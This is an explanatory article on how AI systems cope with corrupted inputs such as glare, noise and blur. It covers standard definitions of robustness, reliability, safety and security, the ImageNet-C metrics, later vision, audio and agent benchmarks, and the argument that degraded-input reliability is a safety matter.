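# Robustness to corrupted inputs as a part of AI safety, and its relation to security evaluation

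## Corrupted inputs, robustness, safety and security

Corruption robustness is the degree to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps giving correct answers when its inputs are degraded, for example by noise, blur, fog, dirt, heavy file compression or missing pieces. It matters most where a system acts on its inputs, such as a car that brakes when its camera detects a person. Machine-learning researchers usually measure it by corrupting test inputs in predefined ways and counting the extra mistakes. Security evaluation often alters inputs and counts mistakes too, but the tester plays an adversary who wants the system to fail. People use the words "robust", "reliable", "safe" and "secure" loosely, and what they mean by them partly determines whether a system that copes with fog can also be said to resist an attacker, and whether either ability makes it safe.

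### What a trained model is

A pedestrian detector is software in a car that receives pictures from a camera and returns, many times a second, a list of the places where it finds a person, each with a score. It is normally a trained model, a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect pictures in which people have already marked the pedestrians, run them through the formula, and use an automatic procedure to shift the weights a little each time in the direction that reduces the mistakes. The goal is to find weights w that make the average penalty L(f_w(x), y) small, where x is a picture, y is the right answer and f_w(x) is the model's answer.

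Nobody defines a pedestrian for the model. Training determines what the model does with pictures like those in the training set, but not how it distinguishes people from lamp posts. It can use any regularity that works on those pictures, such as the outline of a body, the fine texture of cloth, or pale pavement if most people in the pictures stand on it. A person looking at a blurred photograph relies on outline and context. If a model relies on texture, blur that a human driver would barely notice can remove the evidence it needs. Unless developers build in a way to abstain, the model also returns an answer for any picture, even a completely black one.

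### Four ways to miss a person

A corruption is a change that degrades an input without changing the correct answer. If a passing lorry throws mud on a car's camera lens, part of the picture goes brown and the rest goes soft, but the pedestrian is still on the crossing. Researchers call the degree of corruption its severity. At the highest severity, the definition fits less well. If mud covers the whole lens, the correct answer is still "pedestrian", but no detector could work it out from that picture. The most one can ask is that the car detects that its camera is blocked and responds sensibly, such as by slowing down or alerting the driver.

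Glare from a low sun also corrupts the input, because it washes out the picture without changing the street. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them the car struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 the count had reached nine, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, and it added software to detect when the camera view had degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the condition that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three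 of the nine crashes.

The investigation was still open in July 2026, so the defect remains an allegation. NHTSA takes it as given that glare makes a camera system perform worse, and alleges that the system failed to detect its own degraded state and to warn the driver. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, also limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may deal with general rain, headlights with darkness and exposure compensation with some light sources. That limit seems right for corruptions generally, because what matters is the image that reaches the model, whatever the weather outside.

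The same car might then be used in another city, where many people wear long capes that hide their legs. The lens is clean and the light is even, but the detector misses some of these people because the training pictures contained hardly any capes. This is a distribution shift, which means any difference between the data developers trained a system on and the data it receives in use. It isn't corruption, because nothing has degraded the input. Muddy pictures are also a distribution shift if the training pictures were all clean. If developers add enough muddy pictures to the training data, they are no longer a shift, but they are still corrupted, because corruption depends on what happened to the input and not on how it compares with the training data.

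In the last case, somebody prints a pattern on a jacket, and the detector misses the person wearing it, though a passer-by can still see him. This is an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a particular system gets it wrong. The jacket's designer tried many patterns against this detector, or one like it, and kept the one that worked. A vandal who smears mud on the lens also acts on purpose, but the mud would hamper any camera system, so it is an ordinary corruption.

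A toy calculation shows how much more effect a tailored change can have than random noise. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total passes a threshold. All the weights have the same size w, and some are negative. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by a small amount ε mostly cancels out, so the total typically moves by about √10,000 × εw, or 100εw. Someone who knows the sign of each weight can move every pixel in the harmful direction, so that nothing cancels and the total moves by 10,000εw. That is a hundred times as far, although no single pixel has changed by more than before. Real detectors are not simple sums, so this is only an intuition. But it explains why researchers distinguish corruption robustness, which is average performance over a chosen set of corruptions not tailored to the system,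 from adversarial robustness, which is performance against the worst change an adversary can make within stated limits.

### Reliable, robust, safe, secure

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary that two international standards bodies issued as technical specification TS 5723, has an entry for each of these four properties:

- Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and in given conditions.
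- Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".
- Safety means that the system, in conditions someone has defined, does not bring about "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". Put more simply, it is freedom from unacceptable harm.
- Security is resistance to "intentional, unauthorized act(s) designed to cause harm or damage" to the system, or protection against deliberate interference.

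The endangering state in the safety entry is close to what engineers call a hazard, a state of a system that can lead to harm in foreseeable circumstances. A blinded camera creates a hazard when the car is heading towards a crossing at 50 km/h with an inattentive driver, even if the crossing turns out to be empty, but not when the car is parked.

ISO/IEC took the definition of robustness from their standard on AI terminology and changed "any circumstances" to "a variety of circumstances". No system could meet the old wording, but the new wording doesn't specify which circumstances count, so almost any system can meet it. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a list of those circumstances.

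A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A detector in an evenly lit warehouse may work for five years without a miss and then fail the first time there is smoke, which makes it reliable in its given conditions but not robust. A detector that misses one pedestrian in five in sunshine, fog and mud alike is robust by the ISO/IEC wording, because it maintains its level of performance, but it is not safe to use in a car. A delivery cart that stops at every unclear image might stop forty times in a morning, which makes it unreliable but, at walking pace on a closed site, probably safe. It is also insecure if anyone can stop it with a sticker. A car whose makers have locked down its software and hardened its detector against every printed pattern they could devise may be secure but still unsafe because it hits people at sunset.

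NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, adopts the ISO/IEC wording for reliability, robustness and safety, and lists adversarial examples among common security concerns. Under this classification, the mud is a robustness problem and the jacket is a security problem, although in both cases a detector missed a person because of what was in the picture.

### Robustness before machine learning

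Older engineering usage did not make this distinction. IEEE's glossary *Software Engineering Terminology* (1990) defines robustness as the degree to which a system still works correctly when it receives invalid inputs or operates under "stressful environmental conditions". The definition covers both inputs and conditions, and does not specify who or what caused the problem.

Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, finds the same wording in an international standard from 2017 and criticises both halves of it. Heat or damp can stop a computer but can't change the logic of a program, so only the half about invalid inputs applies to software, and "invalid" has a narrow meaning. In Ladkin's example of a hospital database of body temperatures, an entry of −30 °C is invalid because no living patient has that temperature, and a program can recognise and reject it. If a member of staff measures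 38 °C but types 36, the entry is mistaken but valid, and a range check will accept it.

Corrupted pictures can still be valid inputs. A muddy picture is a grid of pixel values that are all within range, and so is a picture of the printed jacket. Ladkin notes that mature techniques exist for writing software guaranteed to be free of run-time errors, which make a program halt on input it cannot handle, and he calls such software perfectly robust in the standard's sense. A pedestrian detector could have that guarantee and still report an empty road when someone is on it. The environmental half of the definition is also relevant to corrupted pictures, because fog is part of the surroundings and reaches the detector as pixels.

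Testing practice had the same limit. According to *Robustness testing*, an overview of the older methods, one major approach gives a program many valid and exceptional inputs, and in most cases the program passes if it does not crash or hang. This approach is attractive because the tester never needs to know the right output. Testing a pedestrian detector does require knowing it, which is one reason the definition of corruption requires the correct answer to stay the same, so that the label on the clean picture can also be used for the damaged one.

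Ladkin was writing about *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a court case in which the looseness of the word mattered. The dispute was over Horizon, an accounting system whose records prosecutors had used against sub-postmasters accused of fraud. Counsel for the Post Office called the system robust, meaning roughly that it worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and that controls would deal with the rest. Ladkin replies that this has more to do with reliability, with an added claim about damage control. Ladkin also observes that the standard treats robustness as a matter of degree, so it makes little sense to ask whether a system is robust without asking how robust.

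The other source of the modern usage is the theory of dependable computing. Early work in that field dealt mainly with accidents, while security specialists concentrated on keeping information secret. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues combined the two traditions in one scheme, based on a causal chain. A fault is the cause of an error, and an error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system's service departs from correct service.

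Applied to the detector, the chain runs like this. Mud on the lens is an external fault. It can do harm only if it meets a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one through, and here that might be a model that relied on fine texture. The error is a list of objects with a person missing. When the detector passes that list on, the detector has failed, and its failure becomes an external fault for the software that plans the braking. Redundancy can break the chain before the whole car fails, for instance through a second kind of sensor that still registers the person. (In its July letter NHTSA asked Tesla for all materials related to a company document titled "Radar Saves Us".)

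Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, including whether a fault arises during development or use, inside or outside the system, from nature or people, and with or without malice. Most of the 256 possible combinations make no sense (a lightning strike, for example, has no objective or competence), and the taxonomy keeps 31. A noisy input line is a natural external fault, while an attack is a malicious one. Both usually need a vulnerability to harm the system, and Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder to a physical disturbance that "exploits" a lack of shielding. Robustness here means dependability with respect to external faults, so it covers both natural disturbances and attacks, including the mud, the glare and the jacket.

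The new city fits the taxonomy less well because nothing outside the car has gone wrong, and people are wearing what they always wear. The closest category is specification faults, which include omissions in the description of the environment where the system will operate. Here, somebody failed to write down where the car would drive or failed to collect pictures from there.

The jacket also fits poorly with the paper's definition of security as the absence of unauthorised access to, or handling of, the system's state, because the wearer has not logged in to the system or changed any files. It fits the ISO/IEC entry, which refers to intentional and unauthorised acts, a little better, though it is debatable whether wearing a jacket counts as unauthorised.

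Avižienis and colleagues also point out that some of these properties can conflict. Availability, or readiness to deliver correct service, can conflict with safety, as in the example of the cart that stops forty times a morning, and designers have to trade one against the other. To do that precisely, they would need to measure both, but Avižienis and colleagues report that no consensus had yet emerged on how to measure dependability and security.

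## How corruption robustness is defined and measured

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) proposed a measure of one small part of dependability, the recognition of objects in degraded images. Researchers still use their formulas, but often with changes that make the results hard to compare.

### An average over corruptions

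A classifier is a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "lamp post". Hendrycks and Dietterich define its corruption robustness as

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

In the formula, x is a picture and y is its correct label. The notation (x,y)∼D means that the tester draws a picture and its label at random from D, the distribution that the training pictures came from. A corruption c is a function that turns x into a degraded picture c(x), and f(c(x)) is the label that the classifier f gives to the degraded picture. P is the probability that this label is correct. C is a set of corruptions, and E_{c∼C} averages that probability over the set, weighting each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world. If the only corruption in C left every picture unchanged, the formula would reduce to clean accuracy.

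The score depends heavily on the weight given to each corruption, and for most uses nobody knows the true weights. Suppose a roadside camera faces only two corruptions, light fog on nine degraded days out of ten and mud on the tenth. If its classifier is right 95% of the time in fog and 60% of the time through mud, its corruption robustness is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5%. With equal weights, the same classifier would score 77.5%. The average also hides the 60% accuracy through mud, which is the figure that matters for the safety of someone crossing the road on a muddy day.

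The tester chooses C without reference to f, which separates this measure from adversarial robustness.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

To turn the formula into a test, Hendrycks and Dietterich needed a concrete C. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, and wrote software that damages them in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors).
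- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The ImageNet-C test set contains 15 types of corruption at five severities each, for a total of 75 corruptions. The damage ranges from negligible to what the paper calls "pulverizing", and where possible it varies between images, so that two foggy images have different fog. The final score weights all 15 types equally. This weighting is a stand-in for their real frequencies and gives little indication of whether a deployed system will meet these conditions.

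Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on the test corruptions, and ask those who do so to declare it. Earlier experiments had found that the benefit of training on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. They supply four other corruption types for use during development, which do not count toward the headline score. One of these is spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens, as in the earlier examples of a muddy camera.

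A second test set, ImageNet-P, measures how stable a classifier's predictions are under changes too small to count as corruption. It is based on the quantity E_{ε∼ℰ} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(ε(x)) = f(x) ) ], where ε is a slight change drawn from a set ℰ. The formula compares the classifier's predictions for the changed and original images but does not use the correct label, so a classifier that calls a toucan a pelican in every version of the image scores perfectly.

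The test uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture might slide sideways one pixel at a time, tilt a little or grow brighter. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs in which the model's top answer changes. For noise, each noisy frame is compared with the clean original instead. Dividing the flip probability by that of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, gives the flip rate, and averaging over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate. As the picture's scale changed, ResNet-18, a network from 2015, changed its answer in 15.6% of pairs, compared with 23.5% for AlexNet, so ResNet-18's flip rate was 66%. In a car that processes many frames a second, this instability would make the detector repeatedly lose and regain a pedestrian.

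### Corruption error and relative corruption error

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich report errors instead of accuracy, and divide them by a baseline's errors. Write err_{s,c}(f) for the share of pictures that classifier f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and err_clean(f) for its share of mistakes on clean pictures. The corruption error is

CE_c(f) = Σ_s err_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s err_{s,c}(AlexNet)

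where both sums run over the five severities. The division is there because some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet got 92.3% of pictures wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under changes in brightness, so a raw average would let the noisy types dominate. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Any baseline would do in place of AlexNet, as the paper notes.

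A classifier can have a low corruption error simply because it makes few mistakes anywhere. To isolate the damage that the corruption does, the relative corruption error subtracts the clean mistakes first:

Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s [err_{s,c}(f) − err_clean(f)] / Σ_s [err_{s,c}(AlexNet) − err_clean(AlexNet)]

The two measures can disagree about which of two models is better. The following made-up case uses one corruption at one severity.

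| | Baseline | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures | 40% | 20% |
| Error on corrupted pictures | 80% | 64% |
| Corruption error | 1.00 | 64/80 = 0.80 |
| Added errors under corruption | 40 points | 44 points |
| Relative corruption error | 1.00 | 44/40 = 1.10 |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 20/60 = 33% | 36/80 = 45% |

The newer model makes fewer mistakes than the baseline on corrupted pictures, but corruption adds more mistakes to its total. The last row gives a third measure, which some later tests use, and by that measure the newer model holds up better. It started with more correct answers, so it could lose more percentage points of accuracy but a smaller fraction of its correct answers. Which model "degrades more" therefore depends on whether the loss is counted in points or as a fraction. For someone choosing a detector for a car, the plain corruption error seems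 the most useful of the three, because good performance in sunshine doesn't make up for failing to detect a person in fog. The relative measure is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether progress on clean pictures has also made models more tolerant of corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet with ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18. Clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE rose from 100% to 105.0%. The paper's figures imply that AlexNet got about 79% of the corrupted pictures wrong and ResNet-50 about 61%, so corruption added about 35 points of error to AlexNet and 37 to ResNet-50. They concluded that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed" and that the gains in mCE mostly reflected better overall accuracy.

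The average of 105% covers values ranging from 62% for brightness to 146% for elastic distortion. Brightness changes added only 13 points to AlexNet's error, and with a denominator that small, a difference of a few points changes the ratio a lot.

None of these networks is current, and other results in the same paper break the flat trend. ResNeXt-50, a later design with about the same clean error as ResNet-50, had a relative mCE of 88.6%, and the larger ResNeXt-101 had one of 80.1%. Training ResNet-50 on an additional set of pictures with altered textures lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%, which fits the idea that reliance on fine texture makes a model vulnerable to corruption. Running a standard denoising program on the pictures first made results worse, raising the mCE to 82.1%, apparently because it removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise.

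### Vision-language models and the severity problem

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a tester can ask it questions about a picture instead of collecting a single label. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters and publicly available weights, on 49 kinds of corruption. Forty-two had low, middle and high severity levels, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, were either on or off, which gives 133 settings. The multiple-choice questions came from two existing tests: MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has university-style problems that require more reasoning.

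On MMBench, between 64% and 91% of the low-severity corruptions, depending on the model, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. A few settings caused much larger drops. The largest, 33.9 points, came from upsampling, which enlarges a picture by filling in pixels between the existing ones. Heavy elastic distortion lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in every model.

How bad a corrupted image looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy the models lost. Mild glass blur, which disturbs pixels locally and is hard to notice, lowered accuracy by an average of 8.1 points across the nine models in the main comparison. JPEG compression at its highest severity looks much worse, yet it lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 0.6 for the InternVL3.5 models. The Qwen3-VL models even lost less accuracy as glass blur became more severe, with drops of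 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points at the three levels. Saxena and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this is because the models cut an image into small patches. A distortion that rearranges pixels may spoil these patches in a way that a change of colour or brightness does not.

Severity predicts lost accuracy better within a single corruption than across different ones. When Saxena and colleagues tested individual corruptions at three severities on MMBench, the losses departed from the expected order in 30% of cases, but the rank correlation between severity and lost accuracy was still 0.71. Across all the models, the number of drops above ten points rose from two at low severity to 38 at high severity. On MMMU-Pro, 56% of cases departed from the expected order and the correlation was 0.34, but that test had only 532 questions and most drops were small, so one question answered differently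 could be enough to change the order. Someone who certifies a system at "severity three of five" can probably expect the same corruption to do less harm at severity one, but has learned little about other corruptions.

Because averages conceal the few bad settings, Saxena and colleagues report two measures of the tail:

- The worst-case drop is the largest loss of accuracy in any of the 133 settings. This is the worst item on a fixed list, and an adversary might well find something worse.
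- The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B scored 86.3% on clean MMBench pictures, so its threshold was a loss of 8.6 points, and it crossed that in 13 of the 133 settings, or 9.8%.

The severe-failure threshold scales with clean accuracy, which makes severe-failure rates hard to compare across tests. Gemma-3-12B had a rate of 8.3% on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro, although its worst drop was 32.1 points on MMBench and only 9.9 on MMMU-Pro. Its clean accuracy on MMMU-Pro was 33.0%, so a loss of 3.3 points counted as severe.

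They also ran every test with the picture removed. This no-image baseline measures how many questions a model can answer from the wording alone, and they call the difference between clean accuracy and the baseline visual gain. Visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A model that makes little use of the picture can misleadingly look very robust. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with clean pictures and about 24% with no picture, and in roughly three quarters of the corrupted settings it scored slightly higher than with clean pictures.

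To correct for this, Saxena and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy by the visual gain. They call the result "relative corruption error", although it differs from the quantity Hendrycks and Dietterich defined under that name. A value of 100% means that the model was no more accurate with the corrupted picture than with no picture. Heavy upsampling averaged 65.6% on MMBench.

On undamaged images from MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2% when it answered directly, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 50.0%. Heavily upsampling the images lowered these scores to about 26% and 27%, which removed nearly all the benefit of the extra reasoning.

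Some of the 133 settings do not clearly count as corruptions, because they can change the right answer. Mirroring a picture changes the answer to a question about which object is on the left, and removing the colour can make a question about colour unanswerable. The scoring still uses the original answers. Scores on MMBench fell by 10.3 points when pictures were turned upside down and by 10.1 when their colours were inverted, and some of that loss may come from original answers that are no longer correct. The results for glass blur and upsampling do not have this problem.

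Saxena and colleagues also compute an mCE, but their baseline is the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each test instead of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-4B has an mCE of 77.5% on MMBench relative to Gemma-3-12B, and 98.9% on MMMU-Pro relative to Molmo2-8B. Neither figure is comparable to ResNet-50's 76.7% from 2019, which was computed relative to AlexNet.

### Choosing the questions and looking behind the answer

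Questions that a model can answer without the picture also dilute a robustness score, because their answers stay the same whatever happens to the image. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, argue for leaving them out. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities to the images in 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing tests. They had three small vision-language models answer every version and measured how much the answers to each question varied.

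The measure is a normalised Gini impurity, K/(K−1) × (1 − Σ π_k²), where K is the number of options and π_k is the share of the five severities at which the model chose option k. If a model answers A, A, B, A and C as the picture in a four-option question gets worse, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the score is 4/3 × (1 − 0.44), or about 0.75. Five identical answers score zero, even if all five are wrong, so the score reflects how much the answers change with corruption, regardless of the question's difficulty. All three models showed some variation on 1,750 of the questions. Sui and colleagues built the Bench-C test from the 849 with the highest combined score for variation and difference from the other questions.

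The selection makes differences between models easier to detect, but as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, Bench-C therefore cannot be used to estimate how often models fail in general. Qwen2.5-VL lost 11.5 points of accuracy on it, and would presumably have lost less on the original 4,000. The selection also depends somewhat on which three small models are used. When Sui and colleagues left one out and repeated the selection, between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions remained.

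Their second proposal is to record how a model spreads its confidence over the options, since the top answer can stay the same while the support for it weakens. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model gives it a score of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.4 on the corrupted one, with 0.2 for each of the three other options. It is right both times, so accuracy does not move. Sui and colleagues track two quantities that do:

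- Misalignment is the distance between the top score and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. In the example it rises from 0.1 to 0.6.
- Uncertainty is the normalised entropy of the scores, which is 0 when one option has all the weight and 1 when the options are level. In the example it rises from about 0.31 to 0.96.

The Robustness Alignment Score combines the changes in a model's alignment and confidence. It takes the fall in misalignment and subtracts one penalty if the model becomes more confident while its alignment worsens, and another if it becomes less confident while its alignment improves. In the example, neither penalty applies and the score is −0.5.

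Across 13 models, corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in 12.0% of all cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 4.8%. Accuracy alone would show only the net loss of 7.2 points, although about one answer in six had changed between right and wrong. These hidden changes seem to be the stronger of two reasons to measure more than accuracy. The other is what Sui and colleagues call silent degradation, in which misalignment grows although the answer stays right. On average, misalignment grew by only 0.019 in these cases, compared with 0.679 where a right answer became wrong. Still, the alignment score changes the ranking of models, since Falcon2 lost the least accuracy but mPLUG-Owl3 had the best alignment score.

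### Sound, text and tools

Speech researchers tested recognition in noise long before ImageNet-C, usually by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number actually spoken. Current audio models also answer questions about what they receive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*, tested 11 of them on six tasks with real background sounds, such as rain, barking dogs or children playing. They mixed in one to four sounds at a time, each with the same energy as the speech. These are the results for Qwen3-Omni, one of the stronger models:

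| Background sounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken arithmetic (% correct) | 91 | 63 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| Spoken question answering (score) | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| Recognising the speaker's gender (score) | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Word error rate (%) | 1.7 | 5.7 | 48.4 | 259.6 | 557.2 |

A word error rate above 100% means the model produced many words nobody had said. The results don't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' reading that perception holds up while reasoning collapses. Transcription, a perception task, collapsed, while question answering, which they count as reasoning, barely suffered. A simpler explanation is that one misheard number makes a sum wrong, whereas a longer passage often gives the model several chances to pick up the answer to a question. Some questions may also be answerable without the recording, and a no-audio baseline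 would show this. Four sounds together carry about four times the energy of the speech, and at that level a human listener might miss the numbers too.

Cleaning the input first often made the models perform worse, as it had with images in 2019. Zhang and colleagues tried four standard denoising methods and found that the models were more sensitive to the distortions these methods left behind than to the original noise.

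Results on noisy speech alone can mislead because they include errors the model would also make on clean speech. Subtracting the clean error is meant to correct for this. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio models, reports word error rates on a noisy-speech test that range from 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82.2% for an early preview of GPT-4o Audio. But Zhang and colleagues measured a word error rate of 50% for GPT-4o Audio on clean speech, so much of the preview's error may not come from the noise.

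When an input is severely corrupted, the right response may be not to answer. *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a paper on making audio models more robust, tests recordings with up to 100 times as much noise power as signal, and others with up to 100% of the sound cut out. It counts a refusal as correct at these two extremes but as a mistake at milder levels. The camera with mud over its whole lens is a similar case. Few of the other measures here would give a model credit for declining to answer.

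Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 models that accept text, pictures and sound on 273 questions, applying 14 kinds of damage to the inputs. At the highest severity, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 72.6% when words were missing from the text, to 73.6% with noisy pictures and to 79.9% with typing errors. Low-resolution pictures barely changed its accuracy. The six commercial models were more accurate than the eight others on undamaged inputs, but heavy picture noise lowered both groups' accuracy by about the same amount, 11.6 and 11.3 points.

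Kang and colleagues also had people check whether the corrupted images and recordings were still intelligible, which the definition of a corruption requires but most tests assume without checking. The checkers accepted 96% of items at the lowest severity and 64% at the highest, and rejected 83% of the most heavily covered images. Kang and colleagues excluded rejected items from the scores. This is fair to the models, but the remaining items are easier, so the reported losses are probably too small for the types of corruption with many rejections.

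Here too, more severe corruption did not always hurt performance more. When the pictures were very noisy, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with badly damaged text. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on text that is only slightly wrong, but they did not test this.

Agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as databases and search engines. Their input includes whatever the tools return. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) adds two kinds of noise to existing agent tests. Tool noise includes failed calls, cut-off results, wrong facts and irrelevant padding. User noise includes vague or contradictory instructions and changes of topic. The task must remain solvable after the noise is added, a requirement that replaces the rule that the correct answer must stay the same.

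Across 24 models, tool noise generally did more harm than user noise. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 0.81 on τ²-bench, a test with tools and a simulated user. Its score fell to 0.72 with user noise and 0.61 with tool noise. Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter score that counts a task as solved only if every step was valid, so that an agent gets no credit for reaching the right result by luck.

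The noise that Wang and colleagues use differs slightly from corruption as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it. A language model generates the noise, and they adjusted that model's instructions to maximize the damage to a strong reference agent (they give OpenAI's o3 as an example). They then used the same instructions for every model. The noise is therefore harsher than an average over everyday faults, but it isn't tailored to each system under test. Under tool noise, o3's own score fell from 0.70 to 0.57, a smaller loss than GPT-5.2's.

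## The argument that reliability under degraded inputs is a safety property

GPT-5.2's lower score with faulty tools means that it completes fewer tasks. Whether it is also less safe depends on what the tasks are and what happens when one goes wrong, and the score contains no information about either. The usual argument for counting reliability under degraded inputs as a safety matter supplies the missing steps. It has five premises:

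1. Systems in use will meet degraded inputs.
2. They make more mistakes on those inputs than on clean ones.
3. Accuracy on clean inputs, or on all inputs together, hides the increase.
4. The system often gives no warning that its input is bad.
5. In some uses, the mistakes cause harm.

If all five premises hold, a system's behaviour on degraded inputs is part of its safety in those uses. The first, second and fifth are enough to show that degraded inputs lead to extra harm. The third and fourth explain why nobody prevents it. A developer who knew about the extra mistakes could stop the car from driving itself in fog, and a driver who got a warning in time could brake.

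Amodei, Olah and colleagues presented much of this argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which listed five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. One is robustness to distribution shift, and one of their examples resembles a corruption test. A speech recogniser trained only on clean speech does very badly on noisy speech, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers, as some of them had observed in their own systems. They were especially concerned about this misplaced confidence. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody passes the case to a doctor, and an autonomous agent might overload a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage. The speech example had been observed, but the other two were hypothetical, so the fifth premise was still only plausible.

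*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats robustness and monitoring as separate problems. Robustness includes withstanding rare and extreme events, while monitoring includes detecting unusual inputs and getting models to output confidence estimates. This suggests that a system can be safe on bad input either by still getting the answer right or by detecting that the input is unreliable and using a fallback, such as stopping, asking a person or switching to another sensor. Most corruption tests measure only whether the system gets the answer right.

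### Half the misses from one encounter in a hundred

Suppose a car's detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear conditions and 10% in glare, and 1% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in glare. These invented figures give the following result for 100,000 encounters:

| | Clear | Glare | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share missed | 0.1% | 10% | about 0.2% |
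| Pedestrians missed | 99 | 100 | 199 |

About half of all the misses come from the 1% of encounters in glare. A developer who tests only in clear conditions will report an accuracy of 99.9%, and one who tests on a representative sample of all conditions will report 99.8%. The second figure means twice as many missed pedestrians, although the two accuracies differ by only 0.1 percentage points. The third premise holds because, when errors are rare, even a large relative increase in them barely changes the accuracy.

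In general, if a share p of encounters happens in glare, and the miss rates are e_g in glare and e_c in clear conditions, the share of misses that comes from glare is

p·e_g / (p·e_g + (1 − p)·e_c)

Glare's share of the misses reaches one half when e_g is (1 − p)/p times e_c, which is 99 times in this example. The result therefore depends on a steep rise in errors. If the detector missed only 2% of pedestrians in glare, glare would account for 17% of the misses. With the original miss rate in glare, its share would be 9% if glare affected one encounter in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, and 84% if it affected one in twenty.

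Not all real systems show such steep rises. On ImageNet-C, corruption multiplied ResNet-50's errors by about two and a half. If 1% of pictures were corrupted, they would produce only about 2.5% of the errors, so measuring only clean accuracy would miss very little. But ResNet-50 already got nearly a quarter of clean pictures wrong, so its error rate could have risen only about fourfold at most. Qwen3-Omni rarely misheard clean speech, and adding two background sounds multiplied its word error rate by 28. If 1% of its recordings were like that, they would produce more than a fifth of its errors. The third premise seems to matter most for systems that are very good on clean inputs, which are also the ones people are most likely to trust with something dangerous.

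Another reason to expect a steep rise on the road is that glare can last for several seconds, so a detector tends to miss a person in many consecutive frames. Unrelated mistakes in single frames rarely make it miss someone for the whole approach, because it gets another chance a fraction of a second later. A test on separate pictures cannot measure this effect.

The first premise is hard to dispute for cars. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation". But the calculation needs a numerical frequency, which this description doesn't provide. A car in Arizona encounters more low sun and dust than one in Scotland, so the same detector could be considerably more dangerous in Arizona.

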